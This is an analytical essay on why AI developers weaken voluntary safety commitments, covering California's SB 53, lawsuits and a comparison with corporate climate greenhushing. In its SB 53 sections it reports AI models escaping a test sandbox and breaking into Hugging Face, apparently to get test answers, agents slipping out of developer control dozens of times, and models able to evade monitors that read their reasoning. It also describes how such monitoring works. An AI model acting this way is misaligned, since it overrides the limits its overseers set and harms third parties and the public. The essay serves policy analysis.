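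OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their pledges months before Anthropic did, so they can't have been following its example, as some feared other companies would. Only Meta changed its wording afterwards, six weeks later. That could be imitation, but Meta may well have been working on its new framework before Anthropic's change.

### Competition, cost and changed beliefs

A company whose promise has become inconvenient can keep it, break it or withdraw it. Criticism discourages the company from breaking or withdrawing it, but if people criticize breaches more harshly than withdrawals, it also gives the company a reason to withdraw early. Criticism doesn't make the promise harder to keep, so a company that can keep a promise easily and is confident it will has no reason to withdraw it for fear of criticism. Usually, something else must first make the promise burdensome or leave the company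 unsure it can keep it.

Competition is an obvious possible reason for companies to weaken their pause pledges. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI also reserved the right in its framework to adjust its requirements in response to a rival. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought all the developers had policies they didn't have to apply strictly unless competitors did the same.

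Cost is closely related, since a pause costs more when rivals keep going. But some of the promised safeguards would have been extremely expensive even without rivals. Karnofsky cites the research organisation RAND, which found that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is currently impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said that companies promise to do something expensive and safe later, then go back on it "as soon as the bill comes due", and that he could recall only one exception. Cost could explain this pattern even if nobody scored companies on their conduct.

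Anthropic's staff also say their beliefs changed. Karnofsky had imagined that models would cross a recognisable line, and that a company could then warn the world and expect governments to act. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and thinks a company that paused in it would mostly look alarmist. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had misjudged how favorable the environment for policy and coordination would be. But Karnofsky says the poor outlook for regulation was not new, so it can't explain why the change came in 2026.

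These are the companies' own explanations, and a company would rather blame its rivals than admit that it wanted to avoid bad publicity. The fact that no company officially cited scorecards as a reason is therefore weak evidence that scorecards played no part.

Thomas said that staff across Anthropic could see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. Lovely's article about the ASL-4 promise appeared in May, so that episode can't have started the rewrite, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

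Scrutiny may even have led Anthropic to keep its pledge for longer. Karnofsky says revising it was a long and effortful process that he wishes had been much faster, and nothing like a company changing its policy whenever it likes. Google DeepMind softened its pledge a year before Anthropic did, with far less public argument.

### Where fear of being held to a promise does show

The effect of criticism is easier to see in what Anthropic chose not to promise. Anthropic wants outside experts to review its Risk Reports and had already begun arranging a review of its first one. But it requires a review only when a report both covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Karnofsky explains that the practice is new, that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find, and that Anthropic might regret promising reviews if it couldn't find a reviewer. He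 concedes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower. Anthropic has therefore promised less than it is trying to do, partly because it doesn't want to be bound. A rater who looked only at its promises would miss the additional reviews it is trying to arrange.

The Roadmap supports the same conclusion. Anthropic chose goals that it considered achievable, so the difficulty of meeting them doesn't fully explain why it declined to commit to them. Karnofsky's reason is that a goal may turn out to be a poor use of effort, and the company should then be free to change it. But a company needs to put that freedom in writing only if people will object when it changes a commitment. Karnofsky says he generally wants fewer commitments whose consequences Anthropic doesn't understand well, and would rather companies competed on the quality of their Risk Reports and Roadmaps than on the text of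 their policies.

This is a milder response than silence. Anthropic still published the goals and said it would grade itself on them. It only avoided calling them commitments, so missing one would not count as breaking a promise.

### Evidence that companies are still making promises

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, which suggests that scrutiny isn't driving them to promise less. When Meta removed its instruction to stop at the critical level, it also added loss of control of AI systems to the risks it covers, promised a safety report with each major release, and said it would publish a description of how its models should behave. Google DeepMind added earlier warning levels for some dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published a second framework for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which its Responsible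 Scaling Policy doesn't cover.

The institute linked these additions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Companies may therefore be writing more because the law requires it, while cutting voluntary promises. The longer frameworks show that companies in general haven't stopped disclosing their policies, but they don't show that companies feel free to make demanding promises of their own.

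OpenAI has also continued to publish specific accounts of its safety practices. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, it explained how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. Another AI model reads each agent's full conversation history, including its reasoning, and alerts the company to actions that may go against a user's intent or break the company's security rules. OpenAI said this monitoring covers all its standard internal uses of coding agents, a claim specific enough that a leak or an audit could contradict it.

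But a company takes less risk by describing a measure it already has than by promising a future one, and OpenAI's openness still drew criticism. It was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models, and it acknowledged that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use. None of the companies that had disclosed nothing on the subject got the same recommendation. OpenAI still ranked above them all on risk assessment, so the disclosure can't have hurt its standing much.

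Companies have also become more willing to answer questions from the people who grade them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey drew little or no interest at first, whereas five of the nine companies answered the latest one. He said it was already affecting internal discussions. Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing this, but if he is right, companies do notice their scores, as they would have to for the scores to give them a reason to promise less. xAI did not answer the latest survey, for the first time since the index began. Its overall grade also fell, though nobody outside the company knows why it stopped responding.

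### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Comparing the promises that companies delete with those they keep could help show why they promise less. If companies mainly fear being caught breaking promises, we would expect them to delete promises that outsiders can check, or make them vaguer, even when they cost little to keep. If competition or cost is the main cause, we would expect them to delete expensive promises, even those that no outsider could verify. Version 3.0 fits the cost explanation better, because Anthropic dropped a very expensive pledge that depended on its own tests and added reports with public deadlines. A researcher could repeat the comparison on a larger scale by rating the cost and precision of the 710 commitments that Zhu traced through successive frameworks.

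What a company does after it withdraws a promise also suggests why it withdrew it. If it continues the practice, it probably wanted to avoid being held to the promise, whereas if it stops, the practice itself was probably the burden. This test doesn't yet work for the pause pledge, because Anthropic never announced that the pledge had required it to pause, but it does work for external review. If Anthropic obtains a full review of every Risk Report for several years and still declines to promise one, a lack of suitable reviewers will no longer be a convincing reason.

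Placing every leading developer under the same enforceable duty to pause would also help separate the causes. A company that had withdrawn its pledge because of competition should then have little objection to restoring it. If it still refused to write down when it would pause, competition could no longer explain the refusal, although cost or doubts about the value of pausing might.

Drafts and internal messages would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. They could show whether someone removed a promise because it was too expensive to keep, because a rival had dropped the same one, or because of how a breach would look in the press. Karnofsky's post is a partial substitute from one participant at one company, and nobody has published a comparable account of why OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta changed their wording.

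## When the law enforces a company's own framework

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can now be fined as well as embarrassed. Stein-Perlman's worry about walls of shame therefore applies to the law too. A developer that writes a detailed framework gives the state more to enforce, unless the law also requires enough of developers that would prefer to write little.

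### Who the law covers and what it requires

The full duties fall on a "large frontier developer". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines this as a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train models of that size have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents to the state, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

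A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

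The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, reviews before release or extensive internal use, outside assessments, security of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance, risks from using its own models, use of existing standards, and updates to the framework.

A large developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish this document. If it breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

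A covered company therefore can't keep a clean record by publishing nothing, as it could under a simple breach count.

### Where the company sets its own bar

SB 53 prescribes the subjects of a framework much more firmly than its contents.

| Subject | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The framework must describe thresholds | How high the thresholds are |
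| Safeguards | The framework must describe how the company applies them | Which safeguards to use, and whether ever to pause |
| New models | A report by the release date, summarizing risk assessments and their results | Which assessments the framework calls for |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments, sent confidentially to the state | The schedule, if it is reasonable |
| Changes to the framework | Publication within 30 days, with a justification | What to change, and why |

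Companies even have some say over when they must report on a model. They must report on a "substantially modified" model, but their own framework describes how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Google had to make a similar judgment under its own commitment to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to the Midas Project, Google updated a mode of Gemini 3 in February 2026, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that its further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch.

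The rule on changes makes withdrawing a promise much safer than breaking it. A company that expects to miss a commitment can delete it and publish a reason, and the statute doesn't require the reason to be a good one. This protects companies that find a promise unworkable and admit it, as well as companies that find a promise inconvenient.

The Midas Project summarizes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that this flexibility is arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. The Midas Project accepts that legislators shouldn't write the standards, but objects to companies writing them. It would prefer an independent expert body, like the one that sets American accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

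The fines are too small to explain much caution. In the earlier example, each of Firm A's hard promises had a 30% chance of a recorded breach, so if every recorded breach brought the maximum penalty, a hard promise would cost Firm A an average of $300,000 in fines. The Midas Project put OpenAI's value at $730 billion when it criticized the size of the penalties. A company that large has more to fear from the publicity of a state lawsuit, and from having to hand over documents, than from the fine.

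### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53's central duty by not following the framework it published to comply with the law. OpenAI published this Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It sets out four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also describes tiers from 1 to 3 for rating how dangerous a model is.

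*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation in September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's safety reports for these models, called system cards, gave no tier in any category.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. It had rated the new models under the Preparedness Framework and put GPT-6 Astra at "critical", the highest level of cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so those ratings couldn't cover that risk.

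The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* offers some support to each side. OpenAI states that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than a promise to assign four tiers to every model. It defines tiers for only three of the categories, leaving out harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It is therefore hard to call a missing tier for harmful manipulation a breach. OpenAI also warns that most of its loss-of-control tiers may change substantially.

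However, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It also says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and that it documents the results in a model report. SB 53 also requires the report on each new model to summarize the risk assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed loss of control under its framework, and it may have broken the framework if it made no such assessment. Its best answer would be that it assessed the risk and reported the results in another form, without the tier labels.

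OpenAI disclosed that models of the Astra class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the ability to evade such monitors reliably in its description of Tier 2 for loss of control. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Readers therefore had evidence relevant to the tier, but not OpenAI's judgment of whether the model had reached it.

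The statute doesn't define how to count violations, so the possible penalty depends on how a court would count them. A court could count three releases as three violations, for a maximum of $3 million. If it counted each missing tier separately in the three categories that have definitions, there would be nine violations and a maximum of $9 million.

### Whether a thinner framework would have helped OpenAI

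OpenAI could have avoided the complaint about tiers by not describing any. SB 53 requires thresholds, but arranging them in tiers is optional. To that extent, OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by being more specific than the law required.

Leaving out loss of control would have been riskier. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so a framework that ignored the subject would have invited the accusation that it didn't comply. A cautious lawyer would instead have written one vague threshold for loss of control, and each model report could then have included a sentence stating that the model had not crossed it. Critics would have called this empty but would have struggled to call it a violation. The law therefore discourages a company like OpenAI from omitting the subject, but leaves it much of the advantage of being vague.

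Harmful manipulation raises a different problem because it isn't one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote the same document to satisfy the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and it designated the whole document as its framework under California law. California might therefore be able to enforce promises that OpenAI made to satisfy European rules. No court has decided whether it can, but a company worried about this could write a separate, shorter document for California.

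Still, this is a poor example of a company being penalized for an ambitious promise, because the promise was easy to keep. If OpenAI had done the assessments, it only needed to add a few ratings to reports it was already publishing, and if it had not done them, critics were right to ask why.

### The earlier allegation and the state's response

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It concerned the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's defense that the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had found no such autonomy in the model, though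 it admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on approximate ones.

OpenAI added that it had clarified the ambiguous wording in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan that it picks itself and can change when necessary, and to be honest about it.

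SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but not for failures to follow its framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework and fails to follow it therefore has no complete defense in the text, though its penalty might be smaller because the amount depends on severity. This gives companies a reason to write their frameworks clearly, but also to put less in them.

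In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no case devoted to either allegation. It did open a formal investigation after a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

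The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's fixed minimum. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to test how well they could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the attack because the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety evaluation.

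The exclusion may be narrower than that. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to test whether models would deceive it. The duty to report would still depend on whether the escape involved the required kind of deception.

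Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting. That fits the argument that competition led companies to withdraw promises, since a common rule would bind their rivals too.

### Keeping the legal document apart from the voluntary one

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had one document for legal compliance and another, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach to severe risks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework can go beyond current legal requirements and use different definitions of catastrophic risk. The change came three months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework. The accusation may have prompted the change, but the new document also had to serve the European code.

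Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The Midas Project describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped two months later was in the voluntary policy.

OpenAI's compliance document has a similar weakness. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without tying particular ones to particular tiers, and says it "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI also says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company judges what is acceptable. Its promises to reassess the framework every 12 months and to publish material changes within 30 days are among the easiest to check, and both closely follow duties in SB 53. Keeping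 them is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave under a demanding promise, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about shallow treaties.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legally enforceable framework. If every sentence about safety could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones. A separate policy lets a company state goals it isn't certain of meeting, and outsiders can still criticize the company for falling short. The drawback is that the state may be unable to enforce the promises that matter most. The Midas Project points out that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the document was easy to comply with.

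The separation doesn't protect a company completely, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If a company's voluntary policy says it tests every model for a certain danger when it does not, the Attorney General could treat that as a misleading statement even if the compliance document never mentions the test. Breaking a voluntary promise about the future mostly doesn't carry this legal risk, because a company can sincerely intend to run a test next year and then not run it.

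A company also weakens the separation when it uses the voluntary document to defend itself. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework in response to the September allegation, and it says the two frameworks together describe its practices. A prosecutor could ask why OpenAI should get credit under SB 53 for following the Preparedness Framework if that document isn't part of its SB 53 commitments.

### Liability that doesn't depend on a promise

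On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and accuses the company of having "misled and endangered" the public. The two accusations have different effects on the incentive to make promises.

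The accusation of misleading the public depends on what OpenAI said. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them, while it was missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. A developer that had given no assurances would be harder to accuse of this. But vague wording protects a developer less here than it does against a breach count, because a general assurance that safeguards are adequate can mislead people even if it is too imprecise for a rater to check.

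The nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI allegedly created. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. If a court accepts that this endangered the public, a company that had published nothing about safety could be liable for the same conduct.

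The two legal claims partly overlap. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as misleading ones, so the state can also use it against dangerous conduct. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and cites the company's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Those warnings help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable, so statements about safety can become evidence even for a claim that doesn't depend on them.

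OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). In July, KQED had noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that the other developers' silence didn't mean they had had no such incidents. Nuisance law removes the advantage of making few commitments, but a company can still benefit from not disclosing incidents if nobody else discovers them. It can't always keep them secret, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and the state can use subpoenas. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered those subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

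A group of non-profits has sued more broadly. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which Public Citizen and two other groups joined in November 2026, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. It asks for a court order, not money. It first argues that the companies' systems are dangerous because they are already breaking the law without human direction and the companies cannot reliably control them.

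By that reasoning, deleting a safety framework wouldn't be much of a defense. But the plaintiffs also support their argument with the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. A developer that had not published such warnings would have given them less to quote. Here a company's candor about risk can be used against it, and that candor matters to the public at least as much as promises do.

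The five defendants are also the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that have published frameworks. But all five are large American companies, which makes them convenient to sue in California, so the overlap doesn't show that the plaintiffs chose them because of their promises.

### Rules that make silence costly

Lawmakers can reduce the advantage of staying silent by requiring every developer to address the same subjects, as California does with its ten topics. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as the Midas Project notes. But a company that only has to describe its approach to outside testing can describe one that commits it to almost nothing. If the law instead required outside testing before each release, a company would gain nothing by leaving that promise out.

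The European Union gives companies another reason to make commitments. Developers can choose whether to sign its code of practice, but the AI Act applies to them either way. When the European Commission published the code in July 2025, it said that companies that didn't sign would have to show by other means that they complied with the Act. It also said they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because regulators would know less about how they were complying.

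This reverses the incentive that Stein-Perlman described, because the Commission treats a refusal to sign as a reason for closer scrutiny. In the earlier formula, refusing to sign reduces the number of promises but raises the chance that outsiders will detect bad conduct. The strength of the incentive depends on whether regulators actually make the extra requests.

Neither approach gives a company much reason to promise more than the minimum. A developer that adds a demanding, checkable commitment to its California framework takes on a legal duty that rivals without that commitment avoid. The law could offset this by waiving the fine for a first breach if a company that promised more than the minimum promptly discloses the breach and corrects it. SB 53 has no such provision, though the Attorney General could consider prompt disclosure when deciding whether to sue.

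## Greenhushing in corporate climate disclosure

Only about a dozen AI safety frameworks have been published, so it is hard to tell whether companies promise less because they fear being caught falling short. Corporate climate policy offers a much larger sample. Thousands of companies have set public targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and some deadlines have passed. Activists have also spent more than twenty years attacking companies for exaggerating how green they are.

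Greenhushing means deliberately saying little about environmental goals or practices that a company could report, often to avoid scrutiny. Greenwashing, by contrast, is defined in *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) as publicizing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, so that the company looks better than it is. One of the paper's examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of progress. It had installed the system on three of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

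A greenhushing company, which has climate goals but doesn't publicize them, can look the same from outside as a company with no goals. The consultancy South Pole analyzed 68,000 companies and found that 7% had a net zero target, according to FashionUnited. A net zero target is a goal of cutting emissions and removing the rest from the atmosphere. Most of the other 93% probably have no unpublished goals, but some may.

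### How common it is

The best-known figures come from surveys by South Pole, which also develops carbon-offset projects. South Pole (2022) surveyed sustainability heads at more than 1,200 large companies across 12 countries. All the companies had net zero targets, and one in four of those with science-based targets (emissions goals in line with the Paris Agreement) said they would not publicize them. Carrier Management (2022) reported the share as 23% and noted that more than two-thirds of the companies surveyed called themselves heavy emitters.

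Three-quarters of all the companies surveyed had raised their net zero budgets over the previous year, so most did not seem to be giving up on their goals. Ecotextile News' *Companies green hushing on SBTs* reported South Pole's guess that the quiet companies might fear "media scrutiny, NGO critique and the threat of lawsuits".

France was among the leading countries for setting science-based targets, but French companies were among the least likely to publicize theirs. South Pole suggested this could be because France is one of the few countries with explicit rules on corporate climate claims. That is plausible, but one survey can't isolate the effect of a law, because French and British companies differ in many other ways.

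South Pole's next survey covered more than 1,400 companies. New Statesman reported that 44% found it harder to communicate about climate than a year earlier, and that 58% planned to say less about their progress towards net zero. In nine of 14 sectors, most companies were deliberately cutting back on climate communication, according to Green Lodging News. The main reason they gave was that they expected stricter requirements, including from the schemes that certify climate targets. South Pole's interim chief executive suggested in the company's *Survey finds most companies going quiet on green goals* that this might be a "hush" before new rules required every company to report, which would make the silence temporary.

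The 23% figure is the share of companies that would not publicize a target, while the 58% figure is the share that planned to say less about their progress, so the rise doesn't mean that greenhushing more than doubled. A company that publishes its target and then stops advertising it would count only in the 58%.

The surveys have other weaknesses. South Pole questioned companies with dedicated sustainability staff, and such companies are not typical of business. It also earns its money from companies that want to act on climate change, and it sells some products, such as offsets, that critics of greenwashing attack. It therefore has a commercial reason to blame corporate silence on excessive criticism.

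Making fewer climate claims can also be an improvement. NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing* describes how Volvo Group moved away from claiming that particular factories were carbon neutral, while publishing specific, verifiable measures to cut its suppliers' and customers' emissions. Easyjet and Gucci dropped claims based on offsets and set targets for reducing their emissions. Companies like these could truthfully tell a surveyor that they were making fewer climate claims, but the public would have lost nothing useful.

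Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that the number of net zero targets had kept growing despite a political backlash, and described rollbacks as the exception. So even if the surveys are right about how many companies have gone quiet, fear of criticism has not stopped companies in general from making climate promises.

### Why punishing exaggeration can silence cleaner companies

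Lyon and Maxwell begin with a case that seems unfair. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for the best greenwash because it had advertised its renewable energy under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". Exxon, one of the loudest climate change skeptics, attracted less attention from activists. People who thought critics were harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI complained of a similar unfairness.

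To work out how companies would respond, Lyon and Maxwell modeled a company with two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. Outsiders know how likely each activity is to succeed, but not the result. The manager may know the results of both, one or neither, and can publish or withhold what he knows but can't lie. If he reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With some probability the activist finds a hidden failure and punishes the company, for example with a boycott. The activist doesn't punish a company for failing, or for saying nothing at all.

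The threat therefore matters only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose that a success adds one point to the company's value, that a failure adds nothing, and that managers learn each result half the time. A cleaner company's activities succeed 90% of the time and a dirtier company's 30% of the time. The model then gives these values:

| What the manager publishes | Cleaner company, no penalty | Cleaner company, expected penalty of 1 point | Dirtier company, no penalty | Dirtier company, expected penalty of 1 point |
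|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success only | 1.82 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

*Values are after the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Outsiders know which choice a company of each type would make.*

Both companies greenwash when there is no penalty for it. A large penalty leads the dirtier company to admit its failure and the cleaner company to say nothing. Outsiders already expect the cleaner company to do well, so it gains little by proving a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. The dirtier company gains more by proving a success than it loses by admitting a failure, because outsiders expect little of it. If the penalty is smaller, companies with middling reputations are the most likely to keep greenwashing, because a success still impresses people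 and a failure would still disappoint them if they learned of it.

The cleaner company does better by staying silent only because outsiders think its manager may not know the results. If managers learned 90% of results instead of half, silence would be worth only about 0.95 points to the cleaner company, and the company would do better to publish both results. Lyon and Maxwell therefore support policies that encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which track a company's impacts. In their model, no company would adopt one voluntarily, because it is harder for a manager to stay silent when outsiders know he has the facts.

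The evidence they cite mostly concerns the dirtier companies. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Another study found that companies in polluting industries were more likely to disclose their emissions after shareholders filed resolutions against them. Both results fit the model's prediction that scrutiny makes companies with poor reputations disclose more, but neither shows a company with a good reputation disclosing less, which is the part of the model that would explain greenhushing.

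*Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017) explains why a company might not mention a sustainability certification it holds, and calls this a tactic for avoiding hypocrisy. A certificate records a standard that the company has already met, so the company can't break it as it might break a promise. But advertising it invites people to compare it with everything else the company does. On this account, a penalty for hypocrisy can lead companies to withhold news of real achievements as well as promises.

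Companies may also say little about their climate efforts for reasons unrelated to activists. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examines why some organizations do worse after receiving a good rating for social responsibility, at a time when many people think companies should put shareholders first. A company that worries about looking too virtuous to its investors wouldn't disclose more if activists forgave more broken promises.

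### What happened to companies that missed their targets

If activists, journalists and investors punish companies for missing climate targets, the damage should have been visible after 2020, when many early targets expired. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set such targets, using their reports to CDP, an organization that collects environmental data from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or purchased energy.

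| Outcome | Companies | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before reaching it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. Finnair's 2020 financial statements didn't mention the target due that year. By then the airline had two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

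Some companies seem to have dropped targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones. Jiang and colleagues could check the companies that had promised to cut their total emissions, because these companies still disclosed how much they emitted, and found that 63% would have missed their targets. If that share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 missed their targets without reporting it, more than twice as many as the 88 on record. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

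The 88 companies that missed their targets suffered very little. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, the tone of their media coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. One exception was that MSCI, a rating agency, gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. When companies first announced their targets, their media coverage and ratings had improved, but their share prices had not risen.

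The hypothetical company described earlier gained one unit of goodwill from each promise and lost 10 for each recorded breach. Here the media reported a breach at only three of 1,041 companies, or 0.3%, so a company would lose an average of 0.03 units by promising. Even a company that expects to fail should therefore make the promise. This fits the complaint in NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* that the present system rewards ambition over action. Stein-Perlman worried instead that scorekeepers would penalize AI companies too heavily for ambition.

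Journalists covered the failures of three of the 26 companies that acknowledged failing and none of the other 62. The three were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, which had all admitted their failures in their own sustainability reports. After headlines mentioned the failures of FedEx and Kraft Heinz, their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected, respectively, over roughly two weeks. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused this, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the public may punish companies that are open about failure more than those that hide it.

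This problem differs from the one Stein-Perlman described. These companies stood out because they admitted missing their targets, not because they had promised more than others. A manager who read the study would conclude that companies can safely set targets but would be unwise to disclose missing them.

The results also complicate the idea that more ambitious targets lead to more recorded failures. Jiang and colleagues found that ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, but companies may have let them disappear instead. Only two energy companies recorded a failure, while about 39% of companies in that sector had a target that disappeared, the highest share of any sector. Counting only recorded failures would make energy companies look unusually reliable.

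Even though penalties are rare and most failures go unnoticed, a few well-publicized scandals may still frighten managers into greenhushing. The study covered only companies that had set and reported targets, so it can't show how many others stayed quiet because they feared a penalty.

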